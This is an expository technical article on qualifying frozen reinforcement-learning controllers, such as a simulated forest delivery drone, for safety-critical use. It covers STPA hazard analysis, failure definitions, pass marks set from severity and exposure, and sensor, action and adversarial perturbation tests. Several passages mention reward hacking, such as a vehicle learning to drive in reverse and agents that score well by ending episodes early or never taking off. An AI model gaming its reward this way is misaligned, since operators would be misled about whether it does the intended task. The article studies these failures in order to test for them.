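# Qualifying reinforcement-learning agents for safety-critical use: perturbation tests, failure statistics and operating limits

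## What it means to qualify a reinforcement-learning controller

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that score well. The method has produced controllers for racing drones and robotic hands. Training usually produces a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that turn sensor readings into commands, and reviewers cannot read those weights as they would ordinary control software. Anyone who wants to use such a controller to run a machine that can injure people therefore needs another way to decide whether it is fit for the job. Qualification is a documented finding that a particular trained controller is fit for a stated purpose within stated limits.

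### A drone and a tree

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) tries out a method of safety analysis on a simulated task in which a small drone has to fly from one side of a tree to the other without hitting it. The task is one leg of a parcel delivery through a forest.

At each time step, the drone's sensors (a laser range-finder, a satellite positioning receiver and a motion sensor) produce an *observation*. The *agent*, or policy, is the trained controller, a function that turns the observation into an *action*, here a flight command. The simulator calculates where that command takes the drone and returns the next observation and a *reward*, a number that might be slightly positive for progress towards the far side and strongly negative for touching the trunk. An *episode* is one complete run, from the starting position to arrival, crash or time-out.

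Training aims at the rewards of the whole episode, not just the next one. The usual target is the *discounted return* from time *t* onwards, which Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write in its textbook form:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here *R* is the reward at each step, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The drone's developers set γ to 0.99, so a crash 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. They used a common training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, which ran the simulated drone for 20 million steps while adjusting the weights to raise the average return.

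### Why ordinary assurance does not carry over

Engineers normally build an autopilot from separate modules for locating obstacles, planning a path and driving the motors. Each module has its own specification, so engineers can test it separately. Fault tree analysis, a standard safety technique, starts from an accident and works back to the component faults that could cause it. A reinforcement-learning agent that flies around a tree has no such components to analyze. Its weights let it detect trees, but they contain no separate tree detector that a tester could take out and examine.

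*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers writing requirements usually cannot say in advance which action is right in every state, so testers have to judge sequences of steps, and the requirements on the agent overlap with those on the whole vehicle. Errors also build up over a sequence, because each action affects what the sensors pick up next. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) points out that an agent can be robust at every single step and still reach an unsafe state after many steps.

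The forest drone had to keep at least 0.25 m from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 m/s and deliver its parcel within half a metre of the target. Such requirements influence training only to the extent that someone has built them into the reward, and an agent can score highly through behaviour nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a delivery vehicle that learns always to drive in reverse. The drone tests showed a more ordinary mismatch between completing a task and meeting the requirements. Without wind, the agent got past a single tree in all 20 episodes but broke the 0.25 m limit along the way.

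Average return can also hide rare crashes. Suppose two agents each fly round the tree 1,000 times. The first swings wide and gets a return of 80 in every episode. The second cuts close to the trunk and gets 95 in 995 episodes, but hits the tree in the other five and gets −100 each time. Its average return is (995 × 95 − 5 × 100) / 1,000, or about 94, so training for average return will favour the second agent even though it crashes once in 200 flights. Training would favour the first agent only if the return for a crash were below −2,905.

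A common remedy is to count collisions and other violations as a separate *cost* and train the agent to keep its average cost per episode within a budget. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard algorithms of this kind on simulated navigation tasks, with a budget of 25 per episode and 100 test episodes for each agent. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. In most of these results, the mean over all episodes also exceeded the budget, so an ordinary test report would have shown the problem. The exception was constrained policy optimization, whose agents had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but averaged 139 in their worst tenth of episodes.

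Conditions in use also differ from those in training. Wibowo and colleagues divide what can change into five parts: the starting states, how observations arise, how the agent's decisions turn into actions, the dynamics of the environment, and the reward. For the drone, the first four might mean a start closer to the tree, rain on the range-finder, a lagging flight computer and a gust of wind. A changed reward does not affect an agent that has stopped learning. An agent that performs well under one kind of change may not perform well under another. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues mapped tested changes to the observations or to how decisions become actions.

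### One frozen agent, not an algorithm

An algorithm is a procedure for training, and an agent is one result of running it. Training involves chance, for example in the initial weights and in the actions the agent tries. A number called the random seed determines these random choices, so the same algorithm produces a different agent when the seed changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten training runs that differed only in the seed. Split into two groups of five, the runs gave average learning curves that differed significantly (p = 0.0016).

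Seeds can change an agent's behavior as well as its score. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot arm to put a peg into a hole. With some seeds, the agent learned to reorient the peg by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but needed precise timing and was prone to fail on the real arm. The team therefore trained several agents and kept the one that succeeded most often under random errors in its actions.

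A good record for the algorithm is therefore weak evidence about the agent being qualified. Research benchmarks mostly compare methods. For example, *RobustRLlib* (2026) describes a protocol that trains each method from five seeds, freezes the final version of each agent and runs it for 20 episodes in each test condition. This protocol is sensible for comparing methods, but the average over five seeds is irrelevant to qualification because only one of the five agents will be deployed.

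A team qualifies a *frozen agent*, one whose weights no longer change, together with everything else that shapes its behaviour: the sensors, the software version, the computer and the limits on use. The computer is included because its speed can affect performance. Yin and colleagues' camera-guided controller normally took about 5 milliseconds to compute an action. When they slowed this to 60 milliseconds without changing the weights, the arm jittered and performance dropped substantially. Even slight further training produces a new agent, and the old test results do not apply to it.

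Even a frozen agent will not give identical results each time. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms that learn by imitating people rather than by reinforcement, reports that the same frozen controller scored differently in repeated tests on the same ten object placements. Anyone deciding whether to qualify a controller therefore has to treat its test score as an estimate.

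### The limits that go with the decision

Testers find out where an agent stops working by applying *perturbations*, which are deliberate changes to what the agent senses, to what its actions do, or to its surroundings. The results show the *tested envelope*, the range of conditions in which the agent has met the pass mark. The pass mark is the highest failure probability that the responsible people will accept for the use in question. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which the system is permitted to operate. This domain is a decision, and it should lie inside the envelope found by testing.

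In the drone study, the agent got around the tree in every episode in still air and at a wind speed of 2.25 m/s, in 95% of episodes at 4.5 m/s, in 55% at 9 m/s and in 40% at 18 m/s. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that it was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s, around obstacles like those in its training. Whether 4.5 m/s should be within the operating limits depends on the required success rate. One failure in twenty flights might be acceptable for a toy in an empty field, but it would be far too many for a parcel drone over a footpath.

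An envelope can also be much narrower than one would expect from the training. In *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, Raz, Ezra and Williams (2021) tested an agent that steers a high-speed aerospace vehicle from an altitude of 30 km down to 3 km. They had varied the starting conditions throughout 500,000 training episodes, but the agent succeeded every time only when the altitude varied by no more than 5%.

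### Verification, validation, qualification and certification

*Verification* means checking that the agent meets its written requirements, such as the 0.25 m distance. *Validation* means checking that those requirements, and the simulator used for the tests, suit the real job. A drone could pass verification against thick simulated trunks and still be useless in a wood full of thin branches that its range-finder misses. *Qualification* is the decision to accept the agent for a stated use based on that evidence. *Certification* is approval by a public authority with the legal power to allow or forbid that use.

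Usage varies. Marzari and colleagues reserve "verification" for methods that give a mathematical or probabilistic guarantee about a trained agent because, they argue, testing alone cannot rule out rare failures.

A team can qualify an agent for its own purposes even where no settled route to certification exists. The Air Current reports that the first version of ARP6983/ED-324, a planned civil aviation standard for certifying products with machine-learned parts, will cover only frozen models trained by supervised learning (from examples with known right answers). EUROCAE, one of the two bodies drafting the standard, lists a separate analysis of the gaps for reinforcement learning as a draft due in June 2027. Space engineering had no finished rules even for qualification when the European space standards body published its handbook on machine learning (ECSS, 2024).

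### The seven stages of the Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process

One proposal, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025), covers the whole path from requirements to use. The US Army funded the work. Werner, Schumeg and colleagues (2024) described its predecessor, a process for machine learning in general, in *Machine Learning Qualification Process and Impact to System Assurance*. That process is built around measures for qualifying data sets and models, and "cards", which are short standard documents that describe each data set and model.

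The newer process follows the V-model, a long-established engineering diagram. The left arm runs down from requirements to construction, and the right arm runs back up through tests of what the engineers have built. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) covers each phase of the same model for machine-learned components in general. In the table below, the stage names come from the 2025 slides, and the right-hand column applies them to the drone.

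| Stage | What it would involve for the drone |
|---|---|
| 1. AI/ML requirements | Write down the task and its limits: the delivery point, the 0.25 m separation, the top speed |
| 2. Algorithm implementation and simulation environment | Choose a training algorithm; build the simulated drone, trees and wind |
| 3. Reward and cost functions, and safety requirements | Turn the limits into numbers for training and into criteria for testing, with the help of a hazard analysis |
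| 4. Algorithm training | Run the training and freeze the resulting agents |
| 5. Trained agent evaluation and validation | Fly each frozen agent with and without perturbations and record its failures |
| 6. Trained agent comparison and qualification | Compare the candidates and decide whether one of them is acceptable |
| 7. System integration and use | Install the agent in the real drone, test the whole system and put it into service |

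The diagram has two loops. In the first, labelled "Repeat for all algorithms", the team takes every candidate algorithm through the process so that it can compare them in stage 6. It should also repeat the process with different seeds, because agents trained with the same algorithm can differ widely. The second loop leads back from stage 7, because use will generate new requirements. If the drone starts to meet power lines that nobody had thought of, the team has to go back and write a requirement for them. Any agent it retrains to meet that requirement is a new candidate with no test record.

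The public account of the process consists mainly of these slides and leaves unspecified how many agents to train, how many episodes to fly, what pass mark to apply, and who signs the decision. One slide calls stage 6 "Comparison and Qualification" and another calls it "Approval". The difference matters because an agent can outperform two others and still be unfit for use. The drone results also differ between the slides and the 2026 paper. In the slides, the drone keeps its minimum separation in the baseline test and succeeds 55% of the time in "heavy wind". The 2026 paper reports separation violations in the baseline test and success rates of 55% in medium wind and 40% in heavy wind.

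Imrie and colleagues describe a comparable process, AMLAS-RL, in more detail. It has six stages with listed inputs and outputs. The developers test their candidate agents and pass the best one to an independent team, which tries to make it fail using a verification plan the developers have not had access to. In the worked example, a simulated delivery vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and spend no more than 20 time steps in danger zones. It reached the goal in 60.2% of the developers' 1,000 trials and 60.8% of the verifiers' first 500. When the verifiers then started it 250 times within 0.3 m of an obstacle, its success rate fell to 57.6% and its average time in the danger zones rose to more than 23 steps. Imrie and colleagues advised going back to revise the training and test plans.

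## Defining failure and the pass mark

Imrie and colleagues tested a delivery vehicle that narrowly met its 60% success requirement in one set of trials and narrowly missed it in another. The vehicle would have met a requirement of 55% every time and missed one of 65% every time. Before testing, a team therefore has to decide what counts as a failed episode and how often failure is acceptable.

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outline a safety argument that starts from the claim that the system is "acceptably safe". Anyone making that claim has to define "acceptably safe", "system" and the environment in which the system will work. Bragg and Habli also note that overly protective penalties can cancel the benefit of using reinforcement learning, while lenient ones raise the risk. Much of their argument concerns how a system that keeps learning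 in service could change its own behaviour safely, but the developers of a frozen agent need the same definitions.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for working out how a system could cause harm. Most older tools for this date back 50 to 70 years, and Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that their assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete. Fault trees, for example, look for parts that break. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works. This suits a neural network, which can crash a drone even though nothing in the network has broken.

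Senczyszyn and colleagues divide the method into five steps:

1. *Define the purpose.* Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a failed mission. They then list the hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in bad enough surroundings, and turn each hazard into a constraint by stating its opposite.
2. *Model the control structure.* They draw a diagram of what controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up.
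3. *Identify unsafe control actions.* For each command, they ask in what context it would lead to a hazard. Automatic braking is right just after an aircraft lands and dangerous during take-off.
4. *Identify loss scenarios.* They work out why a controller might give an unsafe command, or why a good command might have no effect. A faulty sensor might, for example, report that the aircraft is still in the air.
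5. *Derive safety requirements.* They write down what the design has to do to prevent all this.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) covers the same content in only four steps, with analysts producing requirements along the way.

The distinction between a hazard and a loss is important for testing. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a chemical plant that releases toxic gas. The release is a hazard even if the wind blows the gas away from the nearest town and nobody gets hurt. Engineers can prevent the release, but they can't control the wind. Similarly, a drone that passes 10 cm from a tree without touching it has created a hazard but not caused a loss.

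STPA is also a worst-case method. An unsafe control action stays on the list even if a safeguard would normally catch it, because the safeguard might fail.

### Examining a trained agent one subtask at a time

The second step is hard to apply to a reinforcement-learning agent because a single network has no separate modules to diagram. In RL-STPA, their adaptation of the method, Senczyszyn and colleagues replace the diagram with a list of subtasks. Developers still train the agent on the whole mission, because behaviour that balances several aims may only emerge that way, but they examine it on one subtask at a time.

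They suggest three ways of finding the subtasks:

- divide the mission into phases that follow one another in time;
- group together the states in which the network's internal activity looks similar;
- ask people who know the job where it naturally divides.

Grouping by internal activity requires access to the network, which a customer testing a supplier's sealed product may not have. The other two methods need only recorded flights and some expertise.

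Although the agent has no internal diagram, the system around it can have one. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) applies conventional STPA to a planned flight test in which a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, would fly an aircraft into formation behind a piloted one. Its diagram covers the ground station, the lead aircraft and the elements inside the unmanned wingman, including the safety system that can override the network. A team using RL-STPA would benefit from drawing this outer diagram too, because some accidents start with a bad instruction from the operator or a late correction from another component, and a list of the agent's subtasks would not reveal these causes.

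### The delivery drone

Senczyszyn and colleagues' drone has to take off from a pad, cross open air, fly through a forest and deliver a parcel. They list four losses: death or injury, damage to property, damage to the drone, and failure of the mission. They then name three hazards:

- the drone comes closer than the minimum separation to an obstacle or another aircraft;
- it does not reach its destination;
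- it does not recover from an excessive manoeuvre.

Leveson and Thomas advise linking every hazard to the losses it could cause. The drone's list lacks these links, but they are easy to add. Flying too close or losing control could lead to any of the four losses, whereas a failure to arrive may lead only to the loss of the mission. This difference will matter when the team decides how often each hazard can be allowed to occur.

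Both constraints concern separation. The drone must keep its 0.25 m distance, and if it comes closer, something must detect this and act to prevent a collision. The other two hazards have no constraint of their own. The handbook recommends turning a hazard into a constraint by stating its opposite, which here would also require the drone to reach its target and recover from any manoeuvre it begins.

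The team found the subtasks by dividing successful flights into phases: take-off and flight between points, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. Because the team used only successful flights, recovery from an excessive manoeuvre, one of the three hazards, may never appear as a phase, and then nobody tests it separately.

The published results concentrate on obstacle avoidance, where the agent always starts at the same distance from the tree. This makes the test repeatable, but a drone on a real delivery may arrive at the tree faster, or already tilted, because of what it did in the previous phase. Testers should take at least some starting states from complete missions.

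The team identified four unsafe control actions for this subtask, one for each type in the handbook.

| Type of unsafe control action | What the agent does | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Takes no avoiding action as it approaches an obstacle | Too close to an obstacle |
| Provided in the wrong context | Takes avoiding action when there is no obstacle | No recovery from an excessive manoeuvre |
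| Too early, too late or out of order | Starts avoiding the obstacle too late to pass it safely | Too close to an obstacle |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Does not avoid the obstacle strongly enough | Too close to an obstacle |

The last row does not match its heading. The *STPA Handbook* puts an action of insufficient strength under the "provided" type, and its final type is about duration. The drone's list therefore omits the case where the agent swerves in time and hard enough but turns back before it has passed the trunk. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types cover every possible unsafe control action, but they expect some types to need several entries, and an analyst can miss some of them. The drone's list, for example, could also include a swerve in the wrong direction.

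The agent gives flight commands, and a person watching the recording decides which of them count as "obstacle avoidance". Two analysts could therefore put the same crash in different rows of this table. To count the actions consistently, testers need a rule that a program can apply, for example that an avoiding action is late if the drone has not begun to turn by the time it is 2 m from the tree trunk.

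### What counts as a failed episode

A qualification test needs a yes-or-no answer for each episode. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, propose a definition that combines the task with safety:

$$F(\tau) = \mathbb{1}[\text{goal not reached}] \;\lor\; \mathbb{1}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} C(s_t, a_t) > d\right]$$

Here τ is one complete episode, and *C* is the safety cost of taking action *a* in state *s* at time step *t*. The safety budget *d* is the highest total cost allowed in an episode. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, and ∨ means "or". An episode therefore fails if the agent does not reach the goal, exceeds the budget, or both. For the drone, *C* could be 1 for every time step spent within 0.25 m of an obstacle. If the separation rule allows no exceptions, *d* is 0.

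An agent can satisfy either half of this definition and still be useless. A drone that never takes off has a perfect safety record, as does any agent that ends every episode immediately. A drone judged only on reaching its target may brush past every tree trunk on the way. One of the agents in GS and colleagues' experiments failed its task in about 1.5% of episodes but exceeded its safety budget in 99.8%.

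A milder version of the same problem arises without any trickery. A crash usually ends the episode and stops the safety cost from accumulating, so an agent that crashes early can show a lower average cost than one that completes a long and slightly untidy flight. Under the combined definition, crashing early does not help, because the crashed episode counts as a failure.

Testers have to apply the definition of failure to each episode, because they cannot work out the number of failures afterwards from two separate totals. Suppose a drone fails to arrive in 4 of 200 flights and breaks the separation rule in 6. It has 6 failures if the 4 flights are among the 6, but 10 if no flight is in both groups.

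This definition counts an undelivered parcel the same as a propeller hitting someone in the face. A team can address this by using the combined count for its overall decision and setting a stricter limit for the dangerous failures within it. Separate counts also help the developers see what to fix.

### Two accounts of the same baseline

The drone's baseline test shows how much the definition of failure can matter. The agent got past the tree in all 20 flights. Senczyszyn and colleagues reported in their 2025 slides that it kept the minimum separation, but in their 2026 paper they reported that it did not. They added that the violations caused no loss, but did not give the number of flights affected.

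Under the combined definition, the agent had no failures in 20 flights if the slides are right, and between 1 and 20 if the paper is right, an observed failure rate of 5% to 100%. With a pass mark of 10%, the agent could still pass based on the slides, but based on the paper, three violations would put its observed rate over the limit.

Neither document explains the difference. The slides may describe an earlier agent, or the team may have measured separation differently. The paper's account is safer to rely on because it is more detailed, and it adds that the team changed the reward because the agent had not strictly kept to the separation rule. The paper concludes that the agent is safe to deploy in conditions like those it was trained in. That follows only if arriving without a collision is enough, and the paper lists the 0.25 m rule as a constraint the agent must also meet.

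The team could have avoided some of this uncertainty by fixing how to measure a violation. To score the subtask, they used a penalty that grows as the drone comes closer:

$$\text{penalty} = -5 \times \frac{d_{\text{thresh}} - d_{\text{lidar}}}{d_{\text{thresh}}}$$

With a threshold of 0.25 m, a drone 0.15 m from the trunk scores −2, and one touching it scores −5. These scores are useful for comparing near misses, but they do not define when an episode has failed. The formula also uses the distance measured by the drone's own range-finder, so a test that disturbs the range-finder could distort the score along with the agent's view of the tree. Testers should instead use the simulator's record of the true distance.

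They also have to record that distance often enough. A drone that passes 0.2 m from a trunk 30 cm thick spends about 39 cm of its flight inside the limit. At its top speed of 15 m/s, it covers this in 26 milliseconds, so a log with ten readings a second would probably miss it.

### Setting the pass mark from severity and exposure

The pass mark should depend on how bad a failure would be (severity) and how likely it is that someone or something is in the way (exposure). European drone rules offer a starting point. Their Specific Operations Risk Assessment sets a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who have no part in the operation (European Union Aviation Safety Agency, *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R*, 2025). The agency chose this figure so that drones would pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aircraft do.

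A team can turn a target of this kind into a pass mark for one flight:

$$p^* = \frac{h \, T}{e \, s}$$

In this formula, *h* is the acceptable number of deaths per flight hour and *T* is the length of a flight in hours. The exposure *e* is the probability that a failing drone hits someone, and the severity *s* is the probability that the person dies. Suppose a delivery takes six minutes and one strike in ten would be fatal. If a failing drone would hit someone once in 1,000 cases over a quiet forest, the pass mark is 10⁻⁷ / 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 1,000 flights. Over a busy footpath, where it might hit someone once in 20 cases, the pass mark drops to one in 50,000. These inputs are invented, but they show that the same agent could be fit for one route and unfit for another.

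The target covers the whole operation, including motor and battery failures, so the agent should get only part of the allowance. If it gets a tenth, the pass marks in the example become one in 10,000 and one in 500,000. The calculation also assumes that every failure brings the drone down, in keeping with STPA's worst-case approach. The team could relax the pass marks if it had evidence that most separation violations end harmlessly.

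The European procedure grades the two factors in steps. In the table reproduced in CAA Norway's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class*, a small drone flying at up to 25 m/s is in class 2 over areas with fewer than 5 people per square kilometre and in class 6 over areas with 5,000 to 50,000. The next size up is one class higher in each case. Drones of 250 g or less that fly no faster than 25 m/s are in class 1 everywhere. Senczyszyn and colleagues modelled their drone on the Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized research quadcopter that would qualify for class 1. A drone large enough to deliver parcels probably would not, so its developers should base the severity on the real product rather than the simulated one.

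Leveson, the inventor of STPA, raises a serious objection to all such calculations. She argues in *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* that nobody can predict likelihood with any accuracy, because new systems differ from the old ones that supplied the data, and people change how they use systems. She is criticising the risk matrix, the grid of severity against likelihood that military programmes and many industries use. RL-STPA departs from her approach by estimating how likely each loss scenario is.

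The objection is strongest against the exposure figure, which is often little better than a guess, and against the assumption that use will resemble the tests. It is weaker against the failure rate, which testers can measure under documented conditions. A numerical pass mark is still useful because without one the team has to decide how many failures are too many while looking at the results. The team should use pessimistic values for anything it cannot measure and enforce STPA's constraints even if the agent meets the pass mark.

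### The safety budget, and why to fix it first

The safety budget can affect whether an agent passes as much as the pass mark does. GS and colleagues tested an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot under nine combinations of disturbance. For each, they calculated an upper confidence bound, a value that lies above the true failure probability with a stated confidence. Their pass mark was 0.05. For the same agent, the average of the nine bounds was 0.80 with a budget of 25 per episode, 0.38 with a budget of 50, and 0.03 with a budget of 100, the budget used in their main results.

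A test budget of 25 is stricter than the cost limit of 25 used in training, because the developers limited only the average cost, whereas the test applies its budget to each episode. Under test, the agent exceeded even the average limit, with an average cost between 30 and 49 in the nine conditions. Raising the budget above 100 made almost no further difference, since nearly all the remaining failures were failures to complete the task.

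The pass mark had a similar effect. An average bound of about 0.03 passes at 0.05 but fails at 0.025. Anyone who can adjust both numbers after seeing the results can get almost any verdict. They may do so in good faith, since a slightly looser pass mark seems reasonable when an agent has only just failed.

Before the first test episode, the team should write down the budget, the pass mark and the method of measurement, with a reason for each drawn from the hazard analysis. For example, a budget of 20 time steps is justified if damage starts at about 20 time steps. If the team later finds that a number was wrong, it can change the requirement openly and test again with new episodes.

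### From a hazard to a requirement, evidence and an argument

Imrie and colleagues show how to get such a number. Their process, AMLAS-RL, begins with the safety of the whole system. For the delivery vehicle, they used a hazard and operability study, a structured review of how a system might deviate from its intended behaviour. They found that a total of about 20 time steps in the danger zones over a mission could put the goods at substantial risk. The review also led them to consider the risk to the person who has to retrieve a damaged vehicle after a collision.

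| Consideration | Requirement | Result in 500 random verification trials |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle has to be useful | Reaches the goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6 | 60.8% |
| Time in danger zones can damage the goods | No more than 20 time steps in danger zones | 15.5 on average |
| Recovering a damaged vehicle endangers staff | Collides with the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions | 5.4% |

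In many projects, engineers have to translate system requirements into requirements for the learned component. Here they could use the system requirements unchanged because the agent has complete control of the vehicle. If it controlled only the steering, they would need to work out how much of each requirement the steering could guarantee.

The limit of 20 time steps in the danger zones applies to each mission, but the test reports an average, 15.5. The average would be the same if 400 of the 500 missions had spent no time in the zones and the other 100 had spent 77.5 time steps there, yet a fifth of the missions would have broken the limit. The test should instead report how many missions exceeded 20 time steps. The vehicle did not reach its goal in time in 39.2% of the missions, so at least that share failed under the combined definition. Any missions that reached the goal in time but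 spent more than 20 time steps in the zones would raise the failure rate.

Engineers can also make errors when they turn a requirement into a formula. Imrie and colleagues number the outcomes of a mission, with 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but their printed checks swap these numbers. Taken literally, the checks require the vehicle to collide in at least 60% of missions. The printed reward also has a sign error. It subtracts a negative cost, which rewards the agent for hitting the obstacle. The reported results suggest that the software had both right. A second person should check every such formula against the sentence it came from.

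Each stage of AMLAS-RL ends with a written argument, which the team produces by filling in a standard pattern with its evidence. The team then uses these arguments in the *safety case*, the documented justification for using the whole system. For the vehicle, the team would claim that the agent keeps the risk to goods and staff within limits, break this claim down into the three requirements, and cite the trials for each. A reviewer could then see that the trials that started close to the obstacle contradict the claims about reaching the goal and about the danger zones.

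AMLAS-RL assumes the system-level requirements are correct and leaves the wider safety case to justify them. For the collision limit, that justification would have to include how often people are hurt recovering a damaged vehicle, and why it is acceptable to require such recoveries after as many as one mission in ten.

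## Designing the perturbation tests

A pass mark applies to particular conditions. The same drone might fail once in 10,000 flights in still air and every second flight in a gale. Before counting failures, a team therefore has to choose which conditions to test and work out how to create them in the simulator.

### Where a disturbance enters the control loop

Testers can disturb what the agent senses, what its commands do, or the drone and its surroundings. If a gust moves the drone, accurate sensors show the new position, so the agent can correct for it. A faulty range-finder gives the agent a false distance, and the agent may have no other reading to correct it.

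For RL-STPA, Senczyszyn and colleagues propose ranges for disturbances to the sensors, actuators and environment. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), a study of controllers that learn by imitation, gives specific magnitudes for weakened commands and altered physics.

| Point in the loop | Perturbations | Published sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Noise, bias, occlusion, delay | RL-STPA: noise level 0 to 0.5, up to half the field of view hidden, delay of 0 to 5 frames |
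| Action | Noise, lag, lost authority | RL-STPA: noise level 0 to 0.5, lag of 0 to 5 time steps. *Beyond Conservatism*: commands cut to 85%, or each part of a command lost with a probability of 10% |
| Physics | Mass, friction, wind | *Beyond Conservatism*: mass × 0.80 or 1.25, friction × 0.70 or 1.50. RL-STPA: wind of 0 to 40 mph (about 18 m/s) |
| Surroundings | Layout, visibility, moving obstacles | RL-STPA: fog density 0 to 1; moving obstacles, with no range stated |

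The noise levels in RL-STPA have no units. A level of 0.5 could mean half a metre or half the range of the sensor, so a test plan also needs equations that relate each level to a physical quantity.

### Equations for sensing and action

One way to write a perturbed observation, for sensor channel *i* at time step *t*, is:

$$\tilde{o}_{t,i} = \operatorname{clip}\left(o_{t-d,i} + r_i\,(b_i + \sigma\,\varepsilon_{t,i}),\; o_i^{\min},\; o_i^{\max}\right), \qquad r_i = o_i^{\max} - o_i^{\min}$$

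Here *o* is the true reading, *d* is the delay in time steps, *b* is a steady bias, and ε is a fresh random number from the standard normal distribution. Both *b* and the noise level σ are fractions of the channel's physical range *r*. The clip function keeps the result within the values the sensor can output. If the drone's range-finder measures up to 10 m, a σ of 0.02 gives a typical error of 0.2 m, almost as much as the 0.25 m the drone must keep from obstacles. A σ of 0.5 gives a typical error of 5 m, which makes the sensor useless.

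*RobustRLlib* also offers noise scaled to how much each reading normally varies. This suits a sensor that can register 100 m but nearly always reads less than 5 m.

For occlusion tests, testers need a rule for what value replaces a hidden reading. On a range-finder, zero means the drone is touching something and the maximum means the way is clear. A false maximum is usually more dangerous because it hides an obstacle. Testers also need to convert delays from frames into seconds. At 20 frames a second, a five-frame delay lasts a quarter of a second, in which a drone at its top speed of 15 m/s covers 3.75 m.

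The equation for a perturbed action is similar:

$$\tilde{a}_t = \operatorname{clip}\left(k\,a_{t-\ell} + \sigma_a\,(a^{\max}-a^{\min})\,\eta_t,\; a^{\min},\; a^{\max}\right)$$

In this formula, *a* is the agent's command after the software has limited it to the permitted range, ℓ is the lag, η is another random number, and *k* is the share of its authority that the actuator still has. *MSK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents control a simulated human body through its muscles, only adds noise to the action, then clips the result to the permitted range of −1 to 1.

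Clipping alters the disturbance. When the agent already commands full thrust, noise can only reduce it, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers the average thrust by about 0.04. The order of clipping and disturbance also matters. If the network's raw output is 1.5 and the limit is 1, subtracting 0.2 before clipping still gives 1, but subtracting it afterwards gives 0.8. To represent a weak motor, testers therefore have to clip the command before disturbing it.

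Testers change the physics and surroundings directly in the simulator, for example by making the drone heavier or rearranging the trees, so these changes need no such formula.

### Noise that averages out and bias that does not

Suppose a drone works out its position by adding up velocity readings, 50 a second, and each reading is wrong by about 0.1 m/s. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel. The position error after *n* steps of length Δ*t* grows with the square root of *n*, whereas a constant bias *b* produces an error that grows with *n* itself:

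$$\text{independent noise: } \Delta t\,\sigma\sqrt{n} \qquad\qquad \text{steady bias: } \Delta t\,b\,n$$

After four seconds, or 200 readings, the independent errors move the estimate by about 3 cm. A constant bias of 0.1 m/s moves it by 40 cm, which is more than the drone's minimum separation. A drift that rises steadily from zero to 0.1 m/s moves it by 20 cm, and so does a random error that changes only once a second.

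A test that uses only fresh noise at every step can therefore pass an agent that would hit a tree because of a small calibration error. Testers need both fresh noise and steady bias, since a single false reading may set off a violent manoeuvre before later readings average it out. Conversely, an agent may be able to correct a steady bias in one sensor if another, such as a satellite receiver, shows the drone's true position.

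### Worst-case disturbances of bounded size

Random noise rarely pushes the agent in the most harmful direction at every step. A worst-case test searches for the error that does the most damage within a size limit ε:

$$\tilde{o}_t = o_t + \delta_t, \qquad \|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Under this limit, no number in the observation may change by more than ε. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied such errors to simulated cars turning left across oncoming traffic. Each car's agent received the car's speed and heading and the relative positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles. The team trained a second agent, the adversary, to choose the errors and rewarded it only for collisions. The table gives average success rates for agents trained with two standard algorithms and with IGCARL, the team's method, which trains agents against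 the adversary. Each evaluation used 200 test episodes.

| Size limit ε | Proximal policy optimization | Soft actor-critic | IGCARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 41.3% | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 3.5% | 35.4% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 1.0% | 6.5% | 87.2% |

In one episode that Fan and colleagues examined step by step, the agents they compared with IGCARL collided around steps 15 to 20, after a series of small errors had pushed the car off a safe path. The adversary had in effect found a harmful bias.

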